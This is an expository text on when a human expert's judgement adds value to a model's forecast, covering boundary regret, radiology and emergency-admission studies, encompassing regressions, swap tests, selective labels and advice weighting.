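Many studies test whether a human expert's opinion improves a model's forecast. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that anyone deciding whether to consult the expert should instead ask whether the opinion would change the action. They measure this with *boundary regret*, the loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the expert knows.

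Let $p$ be the model's forecast, $a_0$ the best action at that forecast, and $p_Z$ the forecast after learning the hidden fact. Write $U(a,p)$ for the average payoff of action $a$ when the event has probability $p$. Then

$$\text{boundary regret}=\max_a U(a,p_Z)-U(a_0,p_Z).$$

For A, it is 0.1 if A lives alone and zero otherwise. Its average is 0.01, the value of asking, and Shah and colleagues prove that the two are always equal. Correct updates average back to the original forecast, and the payoff of any fixed action is a straight line in the probability. So sticking with $a_0$ must pay the same on average after the news as before it, which gives

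$$E[\text{boundary regret}]=E\big[\max_a U(a,p_Z)\big]-U(a_0,p).$$

The right-hand side is the value of consulting the person, which is the average payoff of choosing after consulting them minus the payoff of choosing on the model's forecast alone. The result is a form of an identity that decision theorists already knew, and a computer has checked the proof.

Boundary regret is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero for every answer the person might give. Consulting someone therefore has no decision value exactly when the model's choice would remain the best one, or tie for best, whatever they said. In one set of simulated cases, the human's opinion greatly improved the forecasts but had no decision value, because one safe action was always best. The forecasts improved less in another set, where the opinion changed the best action 38% of the time.

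The value of consulting is an upper limit on the actual gain, since people may report their knowledge badly or ignore what they hear. Still, it seems to predict real gains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of information for single cases and across all cases. In its experiments, people's performance improved more with an AI model that offered more decision-relevant information they lacked.

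### Five radiologists and three sets of payoffs

Shah and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters with real experts, using 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had checked for five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. This gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs. An image model estimated the probability of each condition. For each pair, they treated the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth.

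For about 350 images in each pair, the researchers estimated the boundary regret and how much the radiologist's yes or no had improved the forecast. They measured the improvement by *log loss*, a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Then they changed only the payoffs. In one scheme, a missed condition and a false alarm carried the same penalty. In the others, either the missed condition or the false alarm carried five times the penalty of the other mistake.

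| Costlier mistake | Decision threshold | Correlation between forecast improvement and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | +0.477 | 11.2% |
| Missed condition | 17% | −0.051 | 28.3% |
| False alarm | 83% | −0.112 | 97.4% |

The correlations, averaged over the pairs, compare two rankings of the same images. A value of +1 would mean that the images where the radiologist improved the forecast most were also those where following the radiologist's opinion was worth most. The last column covers the tenth of images on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. When false alarms carried a heavy penalty, the estimated boundary regret was zero for 97.4% of these images. Even when the radiologist said yes and the model predicted no, the radiologist's opinion rarely raised the probability to 83%.

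The 97.4% is the best evidence for the argument. Shah and colleagues also say that the correlation inverts when the payoffs change, but this overstates their results. The correlation was positive in all 25 pairs when mistakes carried equal penalties. The −0.051 is close to zero, and 15 of its 25 pairs were positive. The −0.112 comes from only seven pairs, because the boundary regret was zero for every image in the other 18. A larger check with eight radiologists and six versions of the model gave correlations of +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. It is safer to conclude that forecast improvement can stop predicting decision value than that it starts to predict lower decision value.

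### Which cases to send for review

A hospital that can have a radiologist check only one image in ten has to choose which. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the images before anyone had reviewed them. One method ranks them by expected boundary regret, which requires predicting what the radiologist would say and how much acting on it would gain. A simpler method puts the forecasts closest to the decision threshold first. A third ranks images by the expected improvement in the forecast and ignores the payoffs.

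When missed conditions and false alarms were treated as equally bad, reviewing the tenth of the images with the highest expected boundary regret led to about nine more correct decisions per 100 images. Choosing images by closeness to the threshold led to seven more, by expected forecast improvement five, and at random four. When missed conditions were treated as worse, boundary regret and closeness to the threshold tied in 22 of the 25 pairs, and both did much better than forecast improvement. When false alarms were treated as worse, no method gained much, and even perfect hindsight would have gained very little. So a hospital could get most of the benefit by reviewing the forecasts closest to the threshold, which requires no data on its radiologists.

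The gains would probably be smaller with a good model. When false positives and false negatives counted equally, reviewing half the images raised the share of correct decisions by 33 percentage points, so the model alone must have been wrong about at least 33% of the images. The researchers had recalibrated its forecasts, but only by moving them all towards or away from 50%, which can't fix forecasts that are generally too high. The regression that added the radiologists' answers may also have fixed such errors. If so, some of the benefit came from better calibration, which doesn't require a radiologist.

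### When a shift that changes nothing still matters

One forecast often serves several decisions. B's rise from 38% to 40% doesn't change the decision about a visit with a 30% threshold, but it would change the decision about a service with a 39% threshold. A bed manager who adds up the forecasts to plan how many beds to keep free has no threshold for individual patients, so any change in a forecast changes the total.

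The Brier score suits someone who doesn't know which decisions a forecast will serve. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that it reflects the average loss over all possible thresholds, weighted equally. Asking about Patient A's home is worth nothing if the threshold is below 20% or above 40%, and it is worth the most, 0.018, if the threshold is 22%. Averaged over all thresholds, asking is worth 0.0018, half of the 0.0036 by which it improves the Brier score. The factor of two is only a matter of scale. A better forecast is therefore worth something at some threshold, though perhaps not at one that anybody uses. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for a decision about a biopsy. If the plausible range for home visits were 5% to 15%, asking A would be worth nothing.

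Facts that are worthless separately can also be valuable together. Suppose a patient's risk is 12%, plus 10 points if nobody can collect his prescriptions and another 10 if he misunderstood his discharge instructions. Each problem affects half of such patients, independently of the other, so the forecast is 22%. Asking about either problem alone moves the forecast to 17% or 27%, both below the threshold for a visit. But one patient in four has both problems and a risk of 32%, which is above the threshold, so asking about both is worth 0.005. Amin and colleagues call this synergy between two sources of information. Boundary regret can account for it only if the two answers count as a single piece of information, so an office that tested each question separately would drop both.

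Misstated payoffs can send reviewers to the wrong cases. Shah and colleagues chose images for review as if missed conditions and false alarms were equally bad, then scored the results with missed conditions counting five times as much. With a fifth of the images reviewed, this gave about a third less benefit than choosing with the correct payoffs, and the two selections had no images in common. This mistake is easy to make because accuracy, the most common measure that Flores and colleagues found in papers at two machine-learning conferences in 2024, treats all errors as equally bad.

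The forecasts may also be wrong. In simulations, Shah and colleagues multiplied or divided the odds in one forecast by about 2.7, which would turn 22% into 43% or 9%. When they distorted the model's forecast this way, their method showed a benefit from consulting the human in about half of the cases where there was none. When they distorted the updated forecast instead, the method showed a false benefit in 23% to 40% of the cases where one safe action was always best.

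Errors near the threshold are common but do little harm. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) proves this for a similar choice, whether an AI agent should use an optional skill on a task. If a wrong estimate leads to the wrong action, the threshold must lie between the estimate and the true value, so the loss can't exceed the error in the estimate. With a threshold of 30%, a nurse who puts a 27% risk at 35% arranges an unnecessary visit, but the average loss is only 0.03. If she knows her estimate is wrong by at most 10 points, a forecast of 45% is enough to justify the visit.

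A predictor may offer no useful guidance for some kinds of case. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) finds that limiting the worst possible loss then means ignoring the forecast and choosing based on the payoffs. An unnecessary home visit wastes 0.3 and a missed one loses 0.7, so a hospital that knew nothing about a patient's risk would send the nurse.

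### Accepting the forecast and rejecting the goal

People can also reject a model's recommendation while accepting its forecast. Most treatment algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, as *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes, but a patient may prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. A doctor who follows the patient's wishes may still agree with every probability the algorithm produced.

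A factual override changes the forecast and a value-based override changes the threshold, but both can lead to the same action. A nurse might send a visit to patient A because A lives alone, which raises her estimate of the risk to 40%. Or she might accept the forecast of 22% but think that sparing someone so frail another hospital stay is worth 2 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 15%.

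Some facts change what an action would achieve without changing the forecast. In Douglas County, caseworkers justified four decisions not to investigate by noting that the families were already in contact with social workers, or that the parents had been referred to a counsellor. The risk could have been as high as the score suggested, but a new investigation might have added little. Checking whether the forecasts were accurate would therefore be the wrong way to judge these overrides.

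Judges in Virginia seem to have overridden a model because of their values. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using a risk score to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Age was already one of the model's most important features, so the judges were not adding information, and lowering the forecast because a defendant was young would have been a mistake. But courts have long treated young people as less to blame for their actions. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

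The judges' motives are inferred from their decisions. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac call the pattern "suggestive of alternative objectives" and estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing, which no test of forecasting can settle. Comparisons that score judges only on reoffending omit any other aims the judges had, which *Man and machine* calls the omitted payoff problem. The problem is smaller where judges may legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

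Decisions alone don't show whether a judge who disagrees with a model has private information, has different aims or is making a mistake. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that if every characteristic of a defendant might affect what the judge cares about, any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of aims. To find mistakes, a researcher has to assume that certain characteristics matter only because they predict the outcome. For example, the researcher might assume that a judge may treat defendants of different races differently for reasons unrelated to risk, but uses their past records only to judge risk. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, one group that the judge releases misses court more often than another group that she detains possibly could. (Judges get similar defendants more or less at random, so comparing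 them puts an upper limit on the detained group's rate.) Then neither private information nor different aims can explain her decisions. By this test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of missing court between 2008 and 2013. The finding depends on which characteristics are allowed to affect a judge's aims, and the evidence from Virginia suggests that age should be one of them.

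People who override models can make the distinction much easier to see by recording their forecast separately from their decision. Suppose a nurse believes a patient's risk is 18% but enters 35% because she thinks he deserves a visit. Anyone who later scores her forecasts will conclude that she judges risk poorly, and may ignore her when she does know something the model doesn't. She should leave the forecast at 18% and say that she would set a lower threshold for patients like him. Her colleagues can then argue about that threshold, which would apply to all such patients and might require more visits than the hospital can pay for.

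## Testing whether an expert knows more than the model

If a nurse records her forecasts separately from her decisions, her hospital can check whether she knows something its model doesn't. But just comparing how often she and the model are right can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of readmission and another 100 an 80% risk, and both figures are correct. Predicting "no" for the first hundred and "yes" for the second is right for 160 of the 200 patients, or 80%. Two nurses make their own predictions. The first ignores the records and predicts "yes" only if nobody at home can help the patient. The second reads the same records as the model but judges them inconsistently. The table shows how many patients were readmitted.

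| Model's forecast | First nurse said yes | First nurse said no | Second nurse said yes | Second nurse said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6 of 30 | 14 of 70 |
| 80% | 20 of 20 | 60 of 80 | 56 of 70 | 24 of 30 |

Each nurse is right for 124 patients, or 62%, so both are much less accurate than the model. But the first nurse's predictions would improve the model's. Among patients with a 20% forecast, 60% of the 20 she expected back returned, compared with 10% of the others. If the hospital also predicted "yes" for those 20, it would be right 164 times. The second nurse's predictions add nothing, because patients return at the forecast rate of 20% or 80% whatever she predicts.

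The right question is whether the expert's prediction, $\hat Y$, still helps to predict the outcome among cases with the same features. If it doesn't, the two are conditionally independent, which statisticians write as

$$Y\perp \hat Y\mid X.$$

This holds for the second nurse but not for the first. Each of the three tests below looks for evidence against it.

### Regressing the outcome on both forecasts

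Economists have long faced the same problem with rival forecasts of growth or inflation. They say that one forecast *encompasses* another if the best weighted average of the two would put all the weight on the first, as Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) explain in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*. To test for this, they collect past cases with both forecasts and the outcome, and fit

$$Y=\alpha+\beta f+\gamma h+\text{error},$$

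where $f$ is the model's forecast and $h$ is the expert's. If $\gamma$ is zero, the expert adds nothing to the model. For the first nurse, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the regression gives $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.375$. Her "yes" goes with a risk 50 points higher in one group and 25 points higher in the other, and 0.375 is the average. For the second nurse, $\gamma$ is exactly zero. Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, makes the same point about economic models: a forecast with larger errors can still contain useful independent information, and comparing the errors won't reveal it.

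Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, applied this regression to forecasts of American output between 1976 and 1986. Two commercial forecasters, DRI and Wharton, ran large economic models and then adjusted the results by judgement, often because of information from outside the models. One quarter ahead, their forecasts contained information that a purely statistical model lacked, while that model added no information to theirs. When Fair and Shiller compared the firms' forecasts with those from Fair's own economic model, each contained information the other lacked. Four quarters ahead, Fair's model still added information, but the weight on the firms' forecasts, about a third, was no longer statistically significant.

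These weights don't isolate the value of judgement, because the firms' forecasts also include information from their own models. To test the adjustments alone, $f$ would have to be the same firm's forecast before anyone adjusted it. Timing also affects the weights. A survey of economists received the largest weights one quarter ahead, but the economists had answered later in the quarter than the firms. A doctor who makes her forecast a day after the model may likewise add only information that arrived during that day.

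A model's forecast can get a negative weight without being harmful. Suppose a nurse starts from the model's forecast and always moves it in the right direction, but only a third as far as she should. For a patient with a forecast of 22% who should be at 40%, she says 28%. The regression will give her a weight of 3 and the model a weight of −2, because $3\times28-2\times22=40$. The negative weight makes up for her caution. Fair and Shiller use a similar example to explain the negative weights in their results.

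The test must also use cases that the model was not trained on. Otherwise the model's forecasts will fit the outcomes too closely, and the expert will seem to know less than she does. For yes-or-no outcomes, a linear regression can also predict impossible probabilities. Harvey and colleagues found that the usual significance test is unreliable when forecast errors don't follow a bell curve. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) instead uses a probit regression, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1, and enters both forecasts as log-odds.

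The main weakness of this approach is that it controls for the model's forecast but not for the features themselves. If a hospital's model gives everyone a 30% risk, a nurse who merely reads the records will get a positive weight. This may explain part of a large gain that Shah and colleagues recently found for chest X-rays, where adding a radiologist's yes or no to a model's forecast improved the log loss by 0.387 on average. Their regression used only the forecast and the radiologist's answer, so it can't show how much of the gain came from details in the image that the model had used badly.

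### Swapping doctors' decisions between matching patients

A test that compares only cases with identical features avoids this problem. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents one and applies it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for factors such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. They can also ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

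The study covered 3,617 patients at three American hospitals. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% met this definition. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need it, and compared the doctors' decisions with simple cut-offs on the score.

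| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were the least accurate, though they were presumably trying to avoid missing a dangerous bleed rather than to maximise accuracy. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught almost as many of the serious cases with fewer unnecessary admissions. A hospital manager could easily conclude that the doctors' discretion added nothing.

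The test works as follows:

1. Pair up patients whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' admission decisions but leave their outcomes alone.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong across all the pairs.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times (the study used 1,000 rounds) and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

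If the doctors know nothing relevant beyond the features, chance determines which patient in a pair they admit, so swapping should help as often as it hurts, whereas if they do know something, swapping will usually make the decisions worse. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the swapped decisions do at least as well as the real ones, with ties settled at random. It is roughly the chance that doctors without extra knowledge would have done this well.

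A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted only one of the two patients and only one needed admission. This was true of 44 out of 1,000 pairs with identical features. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them and the wrong one in two. If they had been guessing, the chance of choosing correctly in at least 42 would be less than one in ten billion.

The test therefore gives very strong evidence that the doctors' decisions reflect information missing from the nine inputs. It doesn't measure how much that information is worth, and the 44 pairs are a small part of the sample, so the doctors may have little extra knowledge. The result also applies only to a short list of inputs. A modern model with access to the whole medical record might already have the list of medicines.

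Admission may also have affected the outcome. Only patients in hospital can have an urgent procedure, so admitting someone could make the doctor's prediction come true. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, and that they could see whether patients who were sent home came back. Both facts reduce the problem, but a patient whose bleeding stopped at home might still have had a procedure if admitted. Some of the 42 pairs could have arisen this way.

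With hundreds of features, hardly any two patients match on all of them. Researchers can pair similar patients instead, but a doctor may be reacting to the differences that remain. If one patient is 60 and the other is 70, for example, a doctor who admits only the older one may be going only by age. The more such pairs the test includes, the more likely researchers are to conclude wrongly that the doctor knows something the model doesn't.

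### Groups that the models cannot split

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace identical pairs with larger groups. They choose a class of models, such as all small decision trees or the eight best entries in a competition, then look for groups of cases within which no model in the class can predict who will have the outcome. The cases in a group may differ in many ways, as long as none of the models can use the differences. Formally, a group is *indistinguishable* if, within it, the covariance between the outcome and each model's forecasts is at most some small number $\alpha$. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and it is zero for a forecast that is the same for everyone.

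Within each group, the researchers check whether the expert's predictions go with the outcomes. If they do, a simple regression on those predictions will beat every model in the class, and the size of the improvement has a lower limit:

$$\text{error with the expert}+4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2\;\le\;\text{error of any model}+2\alpha.$$

Both errors are average squared errors within the group, and $\hat Y$ lies between 0 and 1.

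The 4 comes from a limit on how much the expert's predictions can vary. If $\alpha$ is zero, no model in the class can do better than give everyone in the group the average outcome, so its error is at least the variance of $Y$. Fitting a line to the expert's predictions lowers that error by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)}.$$

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most $\tfrac14$ (Popoviciu's inequality), which it reaches when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Dividing $\mathrm{Cov}^2$ by this variance therefore gives at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}^2$.

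Among the patients with a 20% forecast, the covariance between the first nurse's answers and the outcome is 0.08, so the formula guarantees an improvement of $4\times0.08^2$, or about 0.026. The actual improvement is 0.04, from 0.16 to 0.12. It exceeds the guarantee because she said yes to only a fifth of these patients, which makes the variance of her answers 0.16 instead of 0.25.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists were tested against it. Overall, the three did about as well as the models. But in a group of 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight models predicted atelectasis for every patient. Each radiologist correctly identified some patients in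 this group who did not have atelectasis, but missed some who did.

| | Sick patients identified | Healthy patients identified | Right answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 100% | 0% | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 107 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages, which are possible only if 106 of the patients had the condition and 42 did not. The study concludes that radiologists outperform every model in this group. This is true on its chosen measure, a type of correlation that is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same diagnosis. On plain accuracy, two radiologists each get one more patient right and the third gets nine fewer, so a hospital would gain almost nothing here by simply letting radiologists overrule the models.

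A hospital could still use the radiologists' answers to improve its forecasts. When the first radiologist said yes, 79% of the patients had the condition, and when the answer was no, 49% did. A forecast of 72% for all 148 patients has an average squared error of 0.203, and using the radiologist's answers lowers the error to 0.187, a modest improvement. Since the models' answers here were only yes or no, their underlying probabilities might have provided some of that improvement without a radiologist.

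### New information or better use of the old

A positive result in the regression or the group test can mean that the expert has information the model lacks or makes better use of the same features. Alur, Raghavan and Shah say that their test can't distinguish between these explanations, and that both could be true.

In the X-ray study, the radiologists saw only the image, as the models did, so they can't have had private information about the patients. They must have noticed something in the image that the eight models missed or misused. They may also share habits with the five colleagues whose vote counted as the truth, which would make them look better than they are. In a second experiment, people looked at photographs of teams in an escape room, a game in which a group solves puzzles to get out, and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The model had only 33 facts about each photograph,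 such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people, but among teams with similar forecasts from the model, people's guesses still helped predict the result. They could have been using something outside the 33 facts, such as the look on a player's face, or combining the same facts differently.

An expert may outperform the model by using the same features better or by having information the model lacks. If radiologists are better at reading the image, a stronger model may catch up, and the hospital could then stop asking them about these cases. But if a doctor has asked about blood thinners, no amount of extra training on the old features will help. One way to tell the two apart is to repeat the test with a more powerful class of models. If the expert's advantage shrinks as the models improve, it probably came from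 better use of the features.

Exact matching is a more direct test, because no rule based only on the features can separate two patients with identical features. But the result depends on how finely the features describe the patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford score divides haemoglobin into six bands and the pulse into two, so patients who match on these features can have different blood results, which the doctor sees. Alur and colleagues report similar results with other definitions of the features, which makes it less likely that the coarse bands explain the doctors' apparent extra knowledge.

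A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. With only 100 pairs, the same emergency doctors had a p-value of 0.061, which misses the conventional 0.05 threshold. These tests can also hardly detect broken-leg cases. An expert who knows a decisive fact about one patient in 1,000 would use it for about two of the 2,000 patients in 1,000 pairs, too few to affect the result. So a test can show that a doctor's everyday disagreements with the model are worthless and still fail to detect a rare override that she should certainly make.

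### Measuring what each side adds

Once a test has shown that the expert knows something, the next step is to find out how much it is worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* defines the value of one party's information as the extra payoff that an ideal decision-maker could get by using it on top of the other's. If $R$ is the best average payoff achievable with some information, the value of the human's predictions $H$ beyond the model's forecasts $M$ is

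$$R(M\text{ and }H)-R(M).$$

To estimate how much the expert's answers add to the model's forecasts, the researchers fit one predictor of the outcome to the forecasts alone and another to the forecasts and answers together. They choose the best action under each predictor and compare the payoffs. The difference is the average value of information from the home-visit example, with the expert's answers in place of a hidden fact. Like boundary regret, it depends on the payoffs.

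With the payoffs from that example, where a visit costs 0.3 and prevents a readmission worth 1, the model alone yields 0.25 per patient, the first nurse's answers alone yield 0.20, and both together yield 0.28. The first nurse adds 0.03 to the model's payoff, while the second nurse adds nothing. The model adds 0.08 to the first nurse's payoff.

The same calculation can show that people are wasting information. In a study of faked videos, an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from everything on record, and unaided people's judgements about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the predictions. For chest X-rays, the researchers found that radiologists' written reports and five AI models each added value to the other. This is better evidence than the competition data in one respect, because the outcome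 came from blood tests rather than other radiologists' opinions.

In practice, people may gain less. In an experiment with 421 people who guessed house prices, researchers built two equally accurate AI models, one of which used two facts that participants couldn't interpret. That model could add much more to their guesses, but it reduced their average error only slightly more than the other did, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the screen highlighted the facts that gave the AI its advantage, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

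### Why calibration is not enough

Even when the model and the expert are both calibrated, combining their predictions can give worse results than using either alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They prove that any such rule does worse than either party alone in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

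Here is an example with 200 cases:

| Model's forecast | Expert's forecast | Cases | Event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 30% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 80 | 30 |

The model and the expert are both calibrated. Each gave an 80% chance to 100 cases, and the event happened in 80 of them. Each gave a 30% chance to another 100, and the event happened in 30. If we count anything above 50% as a yes, each is right 75% of the time. When one gives 80% and the other 30%, the average is 55%, so averaging means saying yes. Following the more confident of the two also means saying yes, since 80% is further from 50% than 30% is. But the event never happened when they disagreed, so both rules are right only 65% of the time overall.

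Someone who had seen this table would say no whenever the two disagreed, and would be right 85% of the time. The table shows how often the event happens for each combination of forecasts, which calibration leaves out. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs either independence between the two, which nobody can count on with a person and a model, or past data on both parties' forecasts together with the outcomes. The theorem concerns the worst case, so averaging may work well in practice, but the two calibration records alone aren't enough to know that it will.

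The one exception is that a calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always safe to follow, whatever the other predicts. This supports Meehl's rule about broken legs, and Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes. High confidence short of certainty isn't enough, because one in 20 of a calibrated expert's 95% forecasts is wrong, and those could be the ones where the model's prediction differs.

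### When the outcomes are missing

All of these methods need the outcome of every case in the test, but in many settings the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. A judge deciding on bail is partly predicting whether the defendant will miss court, and if she keeps him in jail, the court never learns whether he would have. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that the data contain outcomes only for cases that were decided a certain way. Lenders face it too, since they don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have defaulted.

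The problem is especially bad for the swap test. The informative pairs are those in which the judge released one defendant and detained another with the same features, and the detained defendant's outcome is always missing.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical features, releases 70, of whom seven miss court, and detains 30. A model trained on the released defendants will assign a 10% risk to all 100. If she detained the 30 because of something worrying she heard in court, their risk may be much higher, in which case the model's forecast is too low for the group as a whole. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes both the forecasts and any evaluation of them misleading.

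Without further assumptions, the group's rate could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the 30 would have missed court, to 37%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) derives such ranges for the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. It also shows that a single answer is possible if outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among defendants with the same features, the detained would have behaved like the released. That assumption may be reasonable for some purposes, but it can't be used to test what the judge knows, because making it means assuming that she knows nothing beyond the features.

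Because judges often get similar defendants more or less at random, a comparison between them can narrow the range. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 defendants like these and releases 90, of whom 12 miss court. Counting the 10 she detained, between 12 and 22 of her hundred would have missed court if free. The strict judge's hundred should be about the same, and seven of those she released missed court, so between five and 15 of the 30 she detained would have done so. Their risk is therefore between 17% and 50%. Even the low end is above the 10% for those she released, so her decisions do contain information that the features lack. (With numbers this small it could be chance, and a real study would need thousands of cases.)

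The same differences between judges also let researchers compare judges with an algorithm. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how earlier researchers did this with a method called contraction. They started with the people whom lenient judges released, then had the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew the outcomes for everyone the algorithm would still release, so they could compare it fairly with the stricter judge. The algorithms did better than some of the judges, but this again compares accuracy and doesn't show that the judges knew nothing extra.

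Comparing judges can't show how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in these missing outcomes by assuming that experts are right when they consistently agree. This may be a sensible way to train a model, but using it to test the experts would be circular.

Detention can also reflect a defendant's lack of money, not just the judge's forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges often set cash bail and that defendants who can't pay it may stay in jail. If poorer defendants also find it harder to get to court, detention will predict missed hearings even when the judge has no special knowledge of the defendant.

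A court could learn more by asking its judges to write down a probability for every defendant before deciding on bail. Those forecasts would vary among the defendants the judges released, whose outcomes the court observes, so it could run the regression or the swap test on that group. It would still have no direct evidence about the defendants who worried the judges most, and the judges' private information may matter most in those cases.

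## How people adjust a forecast when they know something extra

A nurse can have information the model lacks and still use it badly. This is hard to detect on a ward, because nobody knows the correct adjustment for a particular patient. Experimenters avoid the problem by inventing the cases. They decide which facts the model receives and which only the person sees, so they can calculate the best possible forecast and measure how far people's forecasts are from it.

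### One weight for every forecast

Suppose a shop's model uses past sales, the price and the season to forecast that the shop will sell 100 boxes of ice cream next week. The manager knows that a street festival outside will add 40 boxes, and festivals are so rare here that past sales hardly reflect them. On her own, she would forecast 80 boxes for an ordinary week, because she judges the price and season less well than the model does, and then add 40 for the festival to get 120. The best forecast is higher than both the model's and hers. It is 140, the model's 100 plus the festival's full effect of 40.

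In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) suspected that people rarely reason this way. They expected people to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the model's, with the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information, a habit they call *naïve advice weighting*. The table shows what happens if the manager weights the two forecasts equally.

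| Week | Model's forecast | Manager's own forecast | Average of the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | 100 | 120 | 110 | 140 |
| No festival | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

In the festival week she stays too close to the model, and in the ordinary week she strays too far from it. A little algebra shows why a different weight wouldn't solve the problem. Let $m$ be the model's forecast, and assume that the model uses its features as well as possible. Let $s$ be the shift that her private information justifies, and $e$ the error she makes in reading the facts that the model also has. Her own forecast is then $m+s+e$. If she gives the model a weight of $w$, she ends up with

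$$wm+(1-w)(m+s+e)=m+(1-w)s+(1-w)e.$$

The best forecast is $m+s$, the model's forecast plus the effect of what only she knows. She can include all of $s$ only by ignoring the model ($w=0$), but she can keep out all of her error $e$ only by copying the model ($w=1$). She could do better by copying the model in ordinary weeks and using her own forecast when there is a festival, but her forecast for the festival week would still be 120. Only weights of −1 on the model and 2 on her own forecast would give 140, and those weights would be wrong the next time her error was different.

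In the first of three experiments, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong showed people online a model's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. The participants tended to give the model's predictions a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The habit of averaging forecasts works well when the forecasters have the same facts. If two managers with the same facts forecast 90 and 110, 100 is a sensible compromise because their errors probably cancel to some extent. Averaging does harm when the forecasts differ partly because of information that only one forecaster has, since it discards some of that information along with the errors.

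### Why people trust their own view too much

No fixed weight is right, but people often give too little weight to information from other sources. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions, possibly because they didn't understand how the AI had reached them. But people also discount information from other people, even when there is nothing to misunderstand.

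*Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which two people separately discovered facts relevant to the same question and could share them. Participants responded much less to facts the other person had discovered than to equally relevant ones they had discovered themselves. This happened even when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly or participants saw the other person's information for themselves, so poor communication does not fully explain it. None of the information came from an algorithm, but a model's forecast also rests on facts that someone else collected, so the same tendency could partly explain why people underweight it.

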